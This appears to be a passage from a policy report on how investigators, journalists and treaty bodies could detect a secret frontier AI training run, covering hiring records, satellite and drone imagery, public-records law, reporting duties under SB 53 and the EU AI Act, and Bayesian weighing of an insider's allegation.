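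The number of people involved also affects the chance that one of them will talk. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of revealing the run, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know about the run | If each has a 1% chance of revealing it | If each has a 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 33% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |

The team size in the first row is close to the 199 authors DeepSeek listed for V3. The probabilities are only illustrative, and real people don't decide independently, since managers will pick people they trust and one person who speaks may encourage others. Baker and colleagues similarly consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

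AI systems are likely to reduce the number of people a training run needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, and predicts that the balance between human and AI labor will shift a great deal within several years. People remain important for now, but Anthropic's staff gave the unreleased Model 2 work that would otherwise have needed more engineers and perhaps more contractors. If AI agents let 10 people do what once took 50, the table's estimate of the chance of a disclosure falls from 39 to 10 percent.

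Scher argues that a covert project needs both human experts and computing power until AI can do most AI research, and only computing power after that. The company would then have less reason to hire, so a lack of new job advertisements would be even weaker evidence against a run. The AI agents' work may leave detailed logs, perhaps more complete than any employee's memory, but those logs are stored on the company's own computers.

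A smaller project would also make it more plausible that most of the staff didn't know, as the employee in the original example claims.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known case of someone inferring a secret program from scientists' behavior comes from the Second World War. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to war work and nuclear research largely stopped. Flyorov was sent to train as an air force engineer, but he kept urging his colleagues to resume the research.

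According to a New York Review of Books account that draws on the historian David Holloway, Flyorov then discovered that American journals had stopped printing new nuclear physics papers. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to press for a Soviet one. APS News (2024), the newsletter of the American Physical Society, describes a March 1946 letter in which the editor of *Physical Review* sent for publication a group of papers that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war.

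Flyorov's letter probably did not start the Soviet bomb program, although popular accounts often say it did. *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that Moscow already had much better evidence. In October 1941 a spy in London had supplied a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after other intelligence arrived about German work on a bomb.

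Flyorov's inference was good because the silence was such a change. After the discovery of fission in Germany in 1938, physicists in several countries had published quickly and built on one another's results. A specialist knew who the leading people were and what they would probably do next. When they all stopped publishing at about the same time, they were unlikely to have simply lost interest.

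Even so, the physicists could have moved to radar or other war work, as most of Flyorov's own colleagues had. An American who noticed a similar silence in Soviet journals in early 1942 could have concluded that the Soviet Union was building a bomb, and would have been wrong. Flyorov had somewhat better grounds, since the papers had begun to disappear before the United States entered the war in December 1941. But he could infer from the silence only that a program probably existed, not where it was or how far it had got.

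What scientists do publish can reveal more. Time magazine described a declassified study by Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, analysts at RAND, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force. They traced the early history of Soviet atomic research largely from Russian scientific periodicals in the Library of Congress. They found that Soviet scientists had started at about the same time as the Americans and had worked on it during most of the war.

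An investigator who tried Flyorov's method on a frontier AI company today would learn very little, because such companies normally publish few details of how they train their models, whether or not they are hiding a run. When a researcher joins one and stops writing papers about training, the usual explanation is commercial secrecy. Scher and colleagues couldn't find enough information even to count the technical contributors at Anthropic and xAI.

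A change in publishing could still be informative about a group that normally publishes. If a Chinese company that had released detailed reports with long author lists suddenly stopped, or if 40 regular authors disappeared from its next report but still worked there, it would be reasonable to ask what they were doing. They might be training an undisclosed model or working on a product, or the company might have decided that its reports were helping competitors.

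### Should anyone track researchers?

People who study how governments could verify an AI treaty have proposed tracking researchers, because some important research needs very little hardware. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in two well-known models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every computer of that size, so the researchers may be easier to find than their chips.

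Scher and Thiergart listed "tracking of relevant personnel" as a possible method, and estimated that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an international body monitor the employment status of people who used to do research that the treaty restricts, or who now work in related fields. The United States and China would also interview such researchers and place auditors in organizations that seemed especially risky.

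They argue that this is feasible because the important group is small. The six contributor lists together contain 2,708 names, and they estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. If ten of those people left their jobs within a few months and nobody could say where they had gone, an intelligence agency would have good reason to investigate.

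Monitoring becomes much less selective with a larger group. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter overall. If an agency followed 20,000 of them and a tenth changed jobs each year, it would have 2,000 moves to examine. A secret project that recruited 50 people would account for 2.5 percent of those moves, so nearly everyone the agency investigated would have done nothing wrong.

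Even people who favor strict verification do not usually propose monitoring researchers' employment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only two included it, both with Aaron Scher as lead author. Five included protections for whistleblowers.

An obvious objection is that governments would be watching people for what they know rather than for anything they have done. Scher accepts that verification methods could be misused for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that some would need extremely careful safeguards. The draft treaty's safeguards would let a researcher's home country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and would keep as much personal and secret information in reports confidential as possible.

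Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. The center is a better precedent for offering researchers good jobs than for tracking them.

Scher also notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. If AI does most of the research, inspectors could concentrate on the systems and leave most researchers alone. That approach is reasonable for a treaty body with access to the company's computers, but it doesn't help a journalist, who has no such access. A journalist who tracks staff instead faces rules on collecting personal data, and could do real harm by publicly connecting the wrong person with a secret project.

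Employment monitoring would also be poorly suited to detecting the most likely form of secret run, one inside an existing company. It could reveal that researchers had left their jobs to join a hidden laboratory, but if OpenAI moved 20 of its own researchers to a secret project, their employment status would not change.

### From job advertisements to people and places

Hiring records are most useful for the first of the four claims, that the capacity exists. But a job advertisement shows only that someone intends to staff a site, so investigators need an image to confirm that the building exists. For the second claim, that the company uses the capacity, a technician's profile that names both the AI company and the site would be fairly good evidence, especially if someone else owns the building. Several such profiles would be better, since people sometimes exaggerate or forget to update them.

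The evidence is much weaker for the third claim, that the company used the capacity for training. Researchers' job titles show that the company trains models somewhere, but rarely connect that work to a particular building. Hiring records alone almost never support the fourth claim, about the particular run. The main exception would be a court document or profile that gave the project's code name and dates, but that would be testimony from someone who knew about the run.

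An insider's account can make these records easier to search. Suppose the insider says the project was called "Juniper" and some of the work took place at a site in a particular county. An investigator could look for old advertisements for technicians there, find the firm that placed them, and check satellite images for new cooling equipment. The investigator might then use profiles to find a few people who worked at the site during the alleged months. If one of them independently remembered the name "Juniper" before the investigator mentioned it, that would be far more valuable evidence than the advertisements.

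## Who can lawfully obtain each kind of evidence?

Outsiders can lawfully learn a good deal about buildings but very little about what the machines inside are doing. A journalist who has traced a job advertisement to an unfamiliar building may photograph it from the road, buy a satellite image of it and ask the county for its permits, but has no right to its meter readings or the cloud provider's traffic records. Research on finding hidden computing often doesn't address these legal limits. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, analyze only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

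### Satellite images

Anyone may buy commercial satellite images of an American data center without asking its owner, but American companies that sell them need a license from the Secretary of Commerce. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorts these companies' satellites into three tiers. A satellite is in Tier 1 if similar images are already available from sources outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies. It is in Tier 2 if only other American licensees offer similar images, and in Tier 3 if nobody else does.

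The government can, for national security or foreign policy reasons, order operators in Tiers 2 and 3 to temporarily limit what they collect or distribute. The conditions for Tier 1 don't require operators to follow such orders, presumably because customers could buy the images abroad.

In 2026 the government obtained a very broad restriction just by asking. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the satellite company Planet Labs delayed its Middle East images by 14 days. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported on April 4 that the government had asked Planet to withhold them until the war ended, and that Planet would comply. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* quotes the company as saying it would do so "voluntarily". Vantor, a competitor, told Reuters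 that the government hadn't contacted it, but that it had restricted access to its images of parts of the region under its own policy.

The restrictions have changed since then. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring Middle East imagery. But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized a November New York Times report that the limits had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On November 30, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) was still reporting Planet's restrictions.

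This matters for AI because companies are building large data centers in the Gulf. Analysts used dated images to check Khazna's statements about its site in the United Arab Emirates, and might now struggle to repeat that work with American images. They could still use Europe's free Sentinel-2 images, which are too coarse for counting cooling fans, or buy sharper ones from Airbus, a European company.

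The restrictions concern a war zone, and there is no sign that the government has sought similar ones for US data centers. But it could probably get them without a formal order, because satellite companies depend heavily on government contracts. According to Abdel-Ghani, the House Intelligence Committee has asked defense and intelligence officials for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold such contracts.

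### Aircraft and drones

A photographer on a public road or in an airplane at a legal height isn't trespassing. However, in *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court held that landowners own at least as much of the space above the ground as they can occupy or use, though it didn't set the height where that ownership ends. A drone hovering just above a data center's roof is therefore legally riskier than one filming the same roof from over a neighbor's field with the neighbor's permission.

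The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides where drones may fly and may soon restrict flights over some data centers. Under current rules, a private company needs a government sponsor to get a drone restriction over its site, according to the law firm Venable (2026). In May, the FAA (2026) proposed letting operators of critical sites apply directly. A data center could qualify if its failure would do serious regional or national harm to several other sectors.

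A site used only for AI training would have a fairly weak case, because banks and hospitals could carry on if it stopped, but a site that also provides cloud services would have a better one. Power plants of 500 megawatts or more could also apply, and these might include the turbines at some AI data centers.

The restriction would normally reach up to 400 feet and stay within the property line, as sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) explains. It would last five years and be renewable, according to an FAA fact sheet (2026). Some operators could still cross the area if they notified the site and crossed in the shortest practicable time, but they couldn't circle overhead taking pictures. They could film from outside the boundary, and the rule wouldn't apply to crewed aircraft. The comment period closed on July 6, and the sponsor requirement remains until the FAA issues a final rule.

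State law can be stricter. Texas makes it an offense to photograph private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance. Journalists challenged the law and won in a federal district court in 2022, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2023 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A reporter should therefore talk to a lawyer before flying a drone near the Stargate site in Abilene.

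Trade-secret law can also apply to photographs taken on a legal flight. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), two photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant in Texas for a client they refused to name. A federal appeals court held that this could be an improper way to discover a secret manufacturing process, even without trespass. A journalist who photographs cooling towers to check a public statement is in a much stronger position, because any passing pilot can see the towers. A rival AI company that ordered the same pictures to learn about a secret cooling design would take a bigger risk.

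### Public records and business secrets

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local laws vary, so some construction records aren't public. Even so, Epoch AI worked mostly from open sources and roughly tripled its database's estimated coverage of the world's AI computing between November 2025 and December 2026.

Anyone can request public records that aren't online. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies' records, and each state has its own law for state and local records. These laws generally cover only records that a public body holds, so nobody can use them to make Anthropic or Amazon hand over a log of computing jobs.

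FOIA also has an exemption for confidential business information, which the Supreme Court widened in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received through the food stamp program. For decades, courts had generally let agencies withhold such figures only if disclosure was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm."

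The Court rejected that test. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that the majority's rule lets a company and the government keep information from the public whenever both want to.

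An AI company that gives a federal agency its power readings in confidence can rely on this decision, and it could easily show that it keeps the readings private. A requester might cite a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which allows agencies to withhold records only if they foresee harm from disclosure. The amendment did not apply to the newspaper's request, which was made earlier, and judges have since disagreed about what it requires for business secrets.

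The Clean Air Act lets companies protect trade secrets in the records they give to regulators, but it doesn't let them keep emissions data secret. A data center with its own gas turbines therefore has to reveal more than one that buys all its electricity from the grid.

State records laws have their own trade-secret rules, and the best-known data center dispute about them was in The Dalles, Oregon. In 2021 *The Oregonian/OregonLive* asked the city how much water Google's data centers there used. The city refused, saying the figures were a trade secret. The county's district attorney, who hears such appeals in Oregon, ordered the city to release them, and the city sued the newspaper to prevent their release.

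The city gave up in December 2022, after 13 months, and released ten years of figures on Google's water use. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city. Residents could now see how much of their supply went to one company, but a yearly total is nearly useless for investigating a training run, because a two-week job would not stand out in it. Daily readings would be more helpful, if the utility had kept them, but Google would have had a stronger argument that those revealed how it ran its business.

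### Confidentiality agreements with local governments

Developers who are still choosing a site often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had a nondisclosure agreement. In Louisiana, records requests by two news organizations found at least 54 agreements signed by elected officials, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

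Companies and officials say the agreements are necessary to protect corporate secrets and negotiate freely. Critics say they give developers an advantage as they seek the best deal from county to county. The agreements can also hide a project for a long time. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that they covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew about the plans more than a year in advance.

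A nondisclosure agreement usually can't cancel a city's duties under a public-records law. Route Fifty (2025) describes how an environmental group in Minnesota used the state's law to obtain hundreds of pages of correspondence about "Project Loon", a confidential data center proposal in Hermantown. But the group already knew about the project. When an agreement prevents officials from mentioning a project, it also keeps outsiders from learning that there is anything to request.

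Attempts to ban the agreements have mostly failed so far. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bans, but that only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure. One of the stricter bills, the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), would have voided the agreements and required their publication.

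Some local governments have restricted nondisclosure agreements on their own. In Pima County, Arizona, all such agreements now expire 90 days before a public vote on a project, and the county must then disclose every detail, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*. That gives the public plenty of time to find out who is behind a proposed building, but it doesn't help expose a secret run at a data center that has been open for years.

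### Company filings, shipping records and personal data

Anyone can read what a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American companies that sell shares to the public have to file accounts and important contracts, but they may black out details from the contracts that aren't material to investors and that they treat as private. A public copy of a cloud contract may be missing the number of chips or the price. Most private American companies don't have to publish accounts. In the European Union, even private limited companies normally file some accounts in a public register, so a developer's European subsidiary may reveal more than its American parent.

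In the United States, the public can see shipping manifests for goods that arrive by sea, and data companies sell searchable copies. An importer can ask the customs service to withhold its name and address, and can renew the request every two years. Manifests for air cargo aren't public, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Panjiva v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2020). AI chips are light for their value, so companies often ship them by air. Finding no sea shipment addressed to an AI company is therefore very weak evidence that it received no chips.

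The EU's data protection law requires investigators who track employees to have a lawful reason for collecting personal information, even from a public profile, although member states must make allowances for journalism. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but state privacy laws may apply. Investigators there could also be sued for defamation if they falsely accuse a named person.

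### What public authorities collect

Public authorities receive much more information than they publish. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so a journalist can't expect an official to check a figure informally.

State utility commissions often approve the special contracts under which utilities supply large data centers. These contracts may give the maximum load and the date when service begins, but commissions commonly let the parties black out such details. Consumer and environmental groups that formally join the case can usually read the full version after signing a confidentiality order, but they can't publish the blacked-out details.

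Privacy rules limit what utilities may release about individual customers. One common version, the 15/15 rule, allows a utility to publish customers' total electricity use only if the total covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15 percent of it. A 600-megawatt campus would exceed 15 percent of almost any local total, so under this rule the utility could not publish that total.

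Most American grid operators are private nonprofit organizations, so FOIA doesn't cover them. They publish hourly demand for large areas. Dominion Energy's Virginia service area can use more than 20 gigawatts, and the example run, at about 100 megawatts with cooling, would add less than half a percent to that. Some operators may have recordings fast enough to detect a training pulse, but they don't routinely publish them for individual customers. A separate federal exemption protects sensitive details about the grid.

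The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, publishes each utility's total sales and a list of grid-connected power plants of at least 1 megawatt, but not the electricity use of individual customers. If it collects a company's survey answers under the federal law that protects statistical surveys, it may use them only for statistics and can't pass them to an agency investigating the company.

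Air regulators are more useful where a site generates its own electricity. Permits often require the operator to record the turbines' fuel use or running hours, and the public can frequently get those records. An investigator could use them to estimate the site's monthly or annual energy use.

Export-control officials see license applications that list the buyer, the destination and the number of chips. They must by law keep this information confidential unless disclosing it is in the national interest, although the relevant congressional committees can request it. Customs officials have similar details about imports. Neither group has a routine reason to follow a chip from an American warehouse to an American data center.

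SEC staff can ask to see the blacked-out parts of a contract. Their job is to check whether investors have been misled, so they would have reason to look into a secret run mainly if it made a company's public statements materially false, as it might if the company had told investors it had paused training.

The European Union collects more information directly from data centers. Since 2024, its rules have required most data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. The example cluster would draw 83 megawatts on GB200s, 166 times that threshold. But the European Commission publishes only combined figures and keeps those for individual sites confidential. Even an official with access to a site's figures would have only yearly totals.

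European law gives the public more access to information about pollution. Public authorities can't cite commercial confidentiality to refuse a request for information on emissions into the environment. As in the United States, this helps mainly with sites that burn fuel.

### Photographs, heat and meter readings in court

American officials who observe a data center themselves have to follow the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Three cases suggest how it would apply.

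In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Environmental Protection Agency didn't need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from the air, because doing so wasn't a search. Dow had refused the agency's request for a second inspection of the 2,000-acre plant in Michigan. The agency then hired a commercial photographer to fly over it, at heights down to 1,200 feet. When enlarged, the pictures could show wires half an inch thick.

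The Court thought that an industrial complex was more like an open field than the area around a home. It suggested that the answer might be different for highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology. That reservation has less force now that anyone can buy a satellite image.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under powerful lamps in his Oregon home. They pointed a thermal camera at the building from a car and found that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that this was a search. Under its rule, the government conducts a search when it uses a device that isn't in general public use to learn details of a home that it couldn't otherwise have learned without going inside.

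In *Kyllo*, the Court relied heavily on the special protection that homes have. A data center isn't a home, so a thermal photograph of its turbines or cooling units seems closer to *Dow*. Thermal cameras have also become cheap and common since 2001, which would make it harder for a company to rely on *Kyllo*.

The third case, *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), is the most relevant to electricity. The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns the local utility and installed meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court held that collecting these readings was a search, because they could reveal what people were doing at home. But it found the search reasonable, since the city needed the data to run the grid and wasn't using it to prosecute anyone.

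The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for law enforcement to obtain. If a city-owned utility began measuring a data center several times a second because an investigator suspected secret training, it would be doing both. The company would have a weaker claim to privacy than a household, but a careful investigator would get a warrant.

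These decisions limit only the government and those acting for it. The Southern Environmental Law Center needed no warrant to fly a thermal camera over xAI's turbines in Memphis, and a privately owned utility that reads its own meter for its own purposes isn't conducting a government search. Private observers are instead subject to trespass law, drone rules, trade secret law and any contracts they have signed.

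### Must a company report the training itself?

A duty to report training runs would save investigators a lot of this trouble, and the United States had one for just over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, certain general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The provisional threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,500 H100s at their peak eight-bit speed, which is half the size of the example cluster.

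The order applied whether or not the company ever released the model, so it would have covered much of what the whistleblower alleges. But it didn't cover runs just under 10^26 operations, and the reports went to the government rather than to the public. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Congress hasn't passed a replacement.

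California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A secret round of post-training on a model already over the threshold should therefore count, even if that round used little compute.

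The law doesn't require a company to announce a training run. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others, so this duty doesn't apply to a model that is never released. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. This requirement would cover a secret model that a large developer's engineers used at work.

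The public can't request those summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. A summary can also describe risks without giving the date, location or size of a run, and it may not cover a model that the company has finished training but not yet used. A company that omitted a dangerous internal model might break SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an official would need other evidence to notice the omission.

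New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it imposed no duty on a run in 2026.

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which the example cluster would perform in about 35 hours. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. This duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break it.

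Because developers plan their computing in advance, they will often have to notify before training ends. However, the duty falls on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the act generally excludes research and development before that point. A company that secretly trained a model in Texas and never offered it in Europe could argue that it had nothing to report.

It is less clear whether the act covers a model used only internally. The act's preamble excludes such a model only if the processes it is used for aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. If Anthropic's in-house use of the unreleased Model 2 was essential to a product sold in Europe, the Commission might argue that the act covered the model. Anthropic could reply that its product would have worked without Model 2, only less well or a few months later. The answer would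 depend on facts about the company's engineering that outsiders rarely know.

Notifications to the Commission aren't automatically public either. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk but must protect trade secrets when it does. An allegedly secret model could be missing from the list because the company never offered it in Europe, hid it illegally or never trained it.

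### What business partners may reveal

Utilities, landlords and cloud providers often have evidence that no one else has. They may reveal some of it voluntarily, but they usually have strong reasons not to.

A utility can confirm that it serves a site and may announce how much power it has agreed to supply. Detailed consumption data is harder to get. California, for example, generally forbids electric utilities to share it with third parties without the customer's consent. Other states have different rules, and a contract with a large data center may add restrictions. A city-owned utility is a public body, so someone can at least file a records request, as the newspaper did in The Dalles.

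A landlord usually knows the tenant, the length of the lease and the maximum power the tenant can draw. Leases often contain confidentiality clauses, but local land records may include a short notice of the lease with the tenant's name. Landlords also describe their tenants to lenders and investors, sometimes in documents that become public.

The federal Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer certain computing services to the public, which can include cloud services, from disclosing the contents of customers' files. It also forbids them from giving other customer records to the government without legal process, consent or a special reason such as an emergency, but it allows them to give those records to private parties. If the act covers the service, it may therefore allow a provider to tell a journalist how many chips a customer used, but not to volunteer the same information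 to a prosecutor. It is uncertain whether the act covers a data center built for one customer.

In practice, a cloud provider's contract with its customer limits what a journalist can learn from the provider. These contracts normally require the provider to keep information about the customer's use confidential, except under legal orders. A provider that broke this promise could face a lawsuit and lose a customer worth billions of dollars. At most, a provider might disclose general facts that the customer had approved, such as the name of a site or the size of a deal.

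An employee of one of these partners is slightly better protected when reporting to the authorities than when going to the press. Federal law protects people from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities. Neither provision clearly covers giving documents to a reporter. The EU's whistleblower directive does protect some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities failed to act adequately on an earlier report.

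Other protections may apply, depending on who the person works for and what they reveal. But training a large model in secret isn't in itself illegal, so before relying on any of these protections, an employee needs to know which law the company may have broken or which public statement it may have contradicted.

If nobody will provide the records voluntarily, a court, regulator, prosecutor or congressional committee may be able to demand them with a subpoena or another legal order. A journalist can't issue one, and a private party normally needs to have a lawsuit under way first.

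Here is how the main kinds of evidence are divided among these groups in the United States, unless the table notes otherwise:

| Evidence | Anyone | Public authorities | Business partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | For sale, except where restricted | Can buy them or use government satellites | No special access |
| Aerial and thermal photographs | Yes, within drone, trespass and trade-secret law | Ordinary aerial photographs of industrial sites without a warrant; thermal images less certain | Landlord may control access to the site |
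| Permits | Usually, with business secrets removed | Full applications | Copies held by builders and owners |
| Electricity use | Mostly regional totals | Some contracts and reports, rarely detailed readings | Utility has the readings but usually can't share them |
| Chip deliveries | Trade totals and some sea manifests | Customs and export-license records, mostly confidential | Sellers have orders and invoices |
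| Contracts and accounts | Public filings, often with gaps | SEC can ask for missing details | Parties have full contracts but usually can't share them |
| Hiring records | Advertisements, profiles and some visa data | Full visa applications and tax records | Recruiters know their clients |
| Network and chip activity | No | With consent or a legal order | Cloud provider may have records but usually can't share them |
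| Reports about models | Mainly for released models | Internal-risk summaries in California; notifications in the EU | No general right to see them |

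## How far should this evidence move belief in an insider's allegation?

Once investigators have lawfully obtained a photograph, a power record or a contract, they have to decide how much it should change their belief in the insider's allegation. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the allegation is true divided by the probability of finding it if the allegation is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change their belief, however well it fits the allegation.

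### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule for changing one's mind is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that the allegation is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply those odds by 3, making them 3 to 3, a probability of 50 percent.

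The CIA analyst Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, applied this rule to warnings of war. Suppose a large country moves troops to the border of a small one. If the move is twice as likely when an invasion is coming as when it isn't, the odds of an invasion double. But an analyst may already believe that the large country is using every kind of threat short of invasion. Such a country would move troops even if it didn't plan to invade, so the ratio of the two likelihoods falls to about 1 and the odds barely change.

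Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compares evidence that fits several explanations to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. New chips, job advertisements for engineers and huge electricity bills are much like this for a large AI developer. An investigator could collect many of these signs, all consistent with a secret training run, and have no more reason to believe in the run than before. Heuer warns that people who look only for support for their favorite explanation usually find plenty, because most of it fits other explanations too.

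Rough probabilities help analysts find out which judgments the conclusion depends on, even though nobody knows the exact values. Zlotnick reports that critics at the time objected that analysts were bound to disagree about the numbers. Defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but less visibly.

### An invented allegation

This example and all its probabilities are invented. An insider says that a company secretly trained a model at a particular data center for three weeks in March, using 100,000 chips. An investigator considers the insider's job, motives and past reliability, and starts with a 25 percent probability that the allegation is true. That figure already takes the insider's statement into account, so the investigator must not count the statement again later.

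In case A, the company has said that it uses the site only to serve customers. The investigator obtains hourly power records, which show a step up on the alleged first day and a step down on the last. A fast meter also recorded the regular pulse of a training run during those weeks. In case B, the investigator has the same evidence, but the company openly trains models at the site.

| Evidence | Probability if the allegation is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
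|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: matching step | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Case A: training pulse | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Case B: matching step | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Case B: training pulse | 97% | 90% | 1.08 |

In case A, a matching step appears only 40 percent of the time if the allegation is true, because the chips may have been busy before the run, and 5 percent of the time by coincidence if it is false. The pulse has a 10 percent chance of appearing without training, because large batches of inference can also make power use rise and fall regularly.

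If the two signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 72. This raises the odds that a large training run took place at the site in March from 1:3 to 24:1, a probability of 96 percent. The evidence doesn't show which model the company trained, how capable it was or who knew about it.

In case B, large jobs start and stop constantly, so the investigator would often find a step on the right dates even without a secret run. A secret run might also take over chips from an announced one without causing a step. The pulse is present on most days, so finding it adds little evidence. The combined likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which raises the probability from 25 to about 30 percent.

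The difference comes entirely from what the company would have been doing if the insider were wrong. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) quotes forensic guidance that describes a likelihood ratio as a measure of how strongly findings support one proposition against another, so the investigator has to state both. The alternative to a secret run is serving customers in case A and ordinary training in case B.

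Academic publishers face a similar problem with text written by AI. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) points out that a hidden watermark in an article is highly informative if the journal banned AI-written prose, but uninformative if the journal allowed authors to use AI and disclose it.

### What a 96 percent detection rate means

The published results for the pulse detector in case B are easy to misuse. Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of simulated training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings that contained no large run. Dividing 96 by 1 gives a likelihood ratio of 96, which by itself would raise the investigator's estimate from 25 percent to 97 percent.

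But both rates come from a simulated facility where the alternative to the large training run was inference. At a site where the company trains large models every day, the detector would report training nearly every day, with or without a secret run. The 1 percent false-alarm rate doesn't apply there, and the ratio is close to 1.

The example uses a ratio of 9 for the pulse instead of 96, even in case A, because real inference may set off the detector more often than simulated inference did.

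A detection rate also isn't the probability that an accusation is true. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95 of about 100 AI-written essays, but human-written essays are so much more common that only about 16 percent of its alarms are correct. An investigator who ran a pulse detector at hundreds of innocent sites would have the same problem with false alarms. The insider helps by giving the investigator a reason to examine one site in particular.

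### Which assumptions matter most?

Independence is a strong assumption in case A. If the company had started a huge batch of model evaluations on the alleged date, that innocent event could explain both the step and the pulse. Before multiplying the two ratios, the investigator should therefore ask how likely the pulse would be at an innocent site where a step had already occurred.

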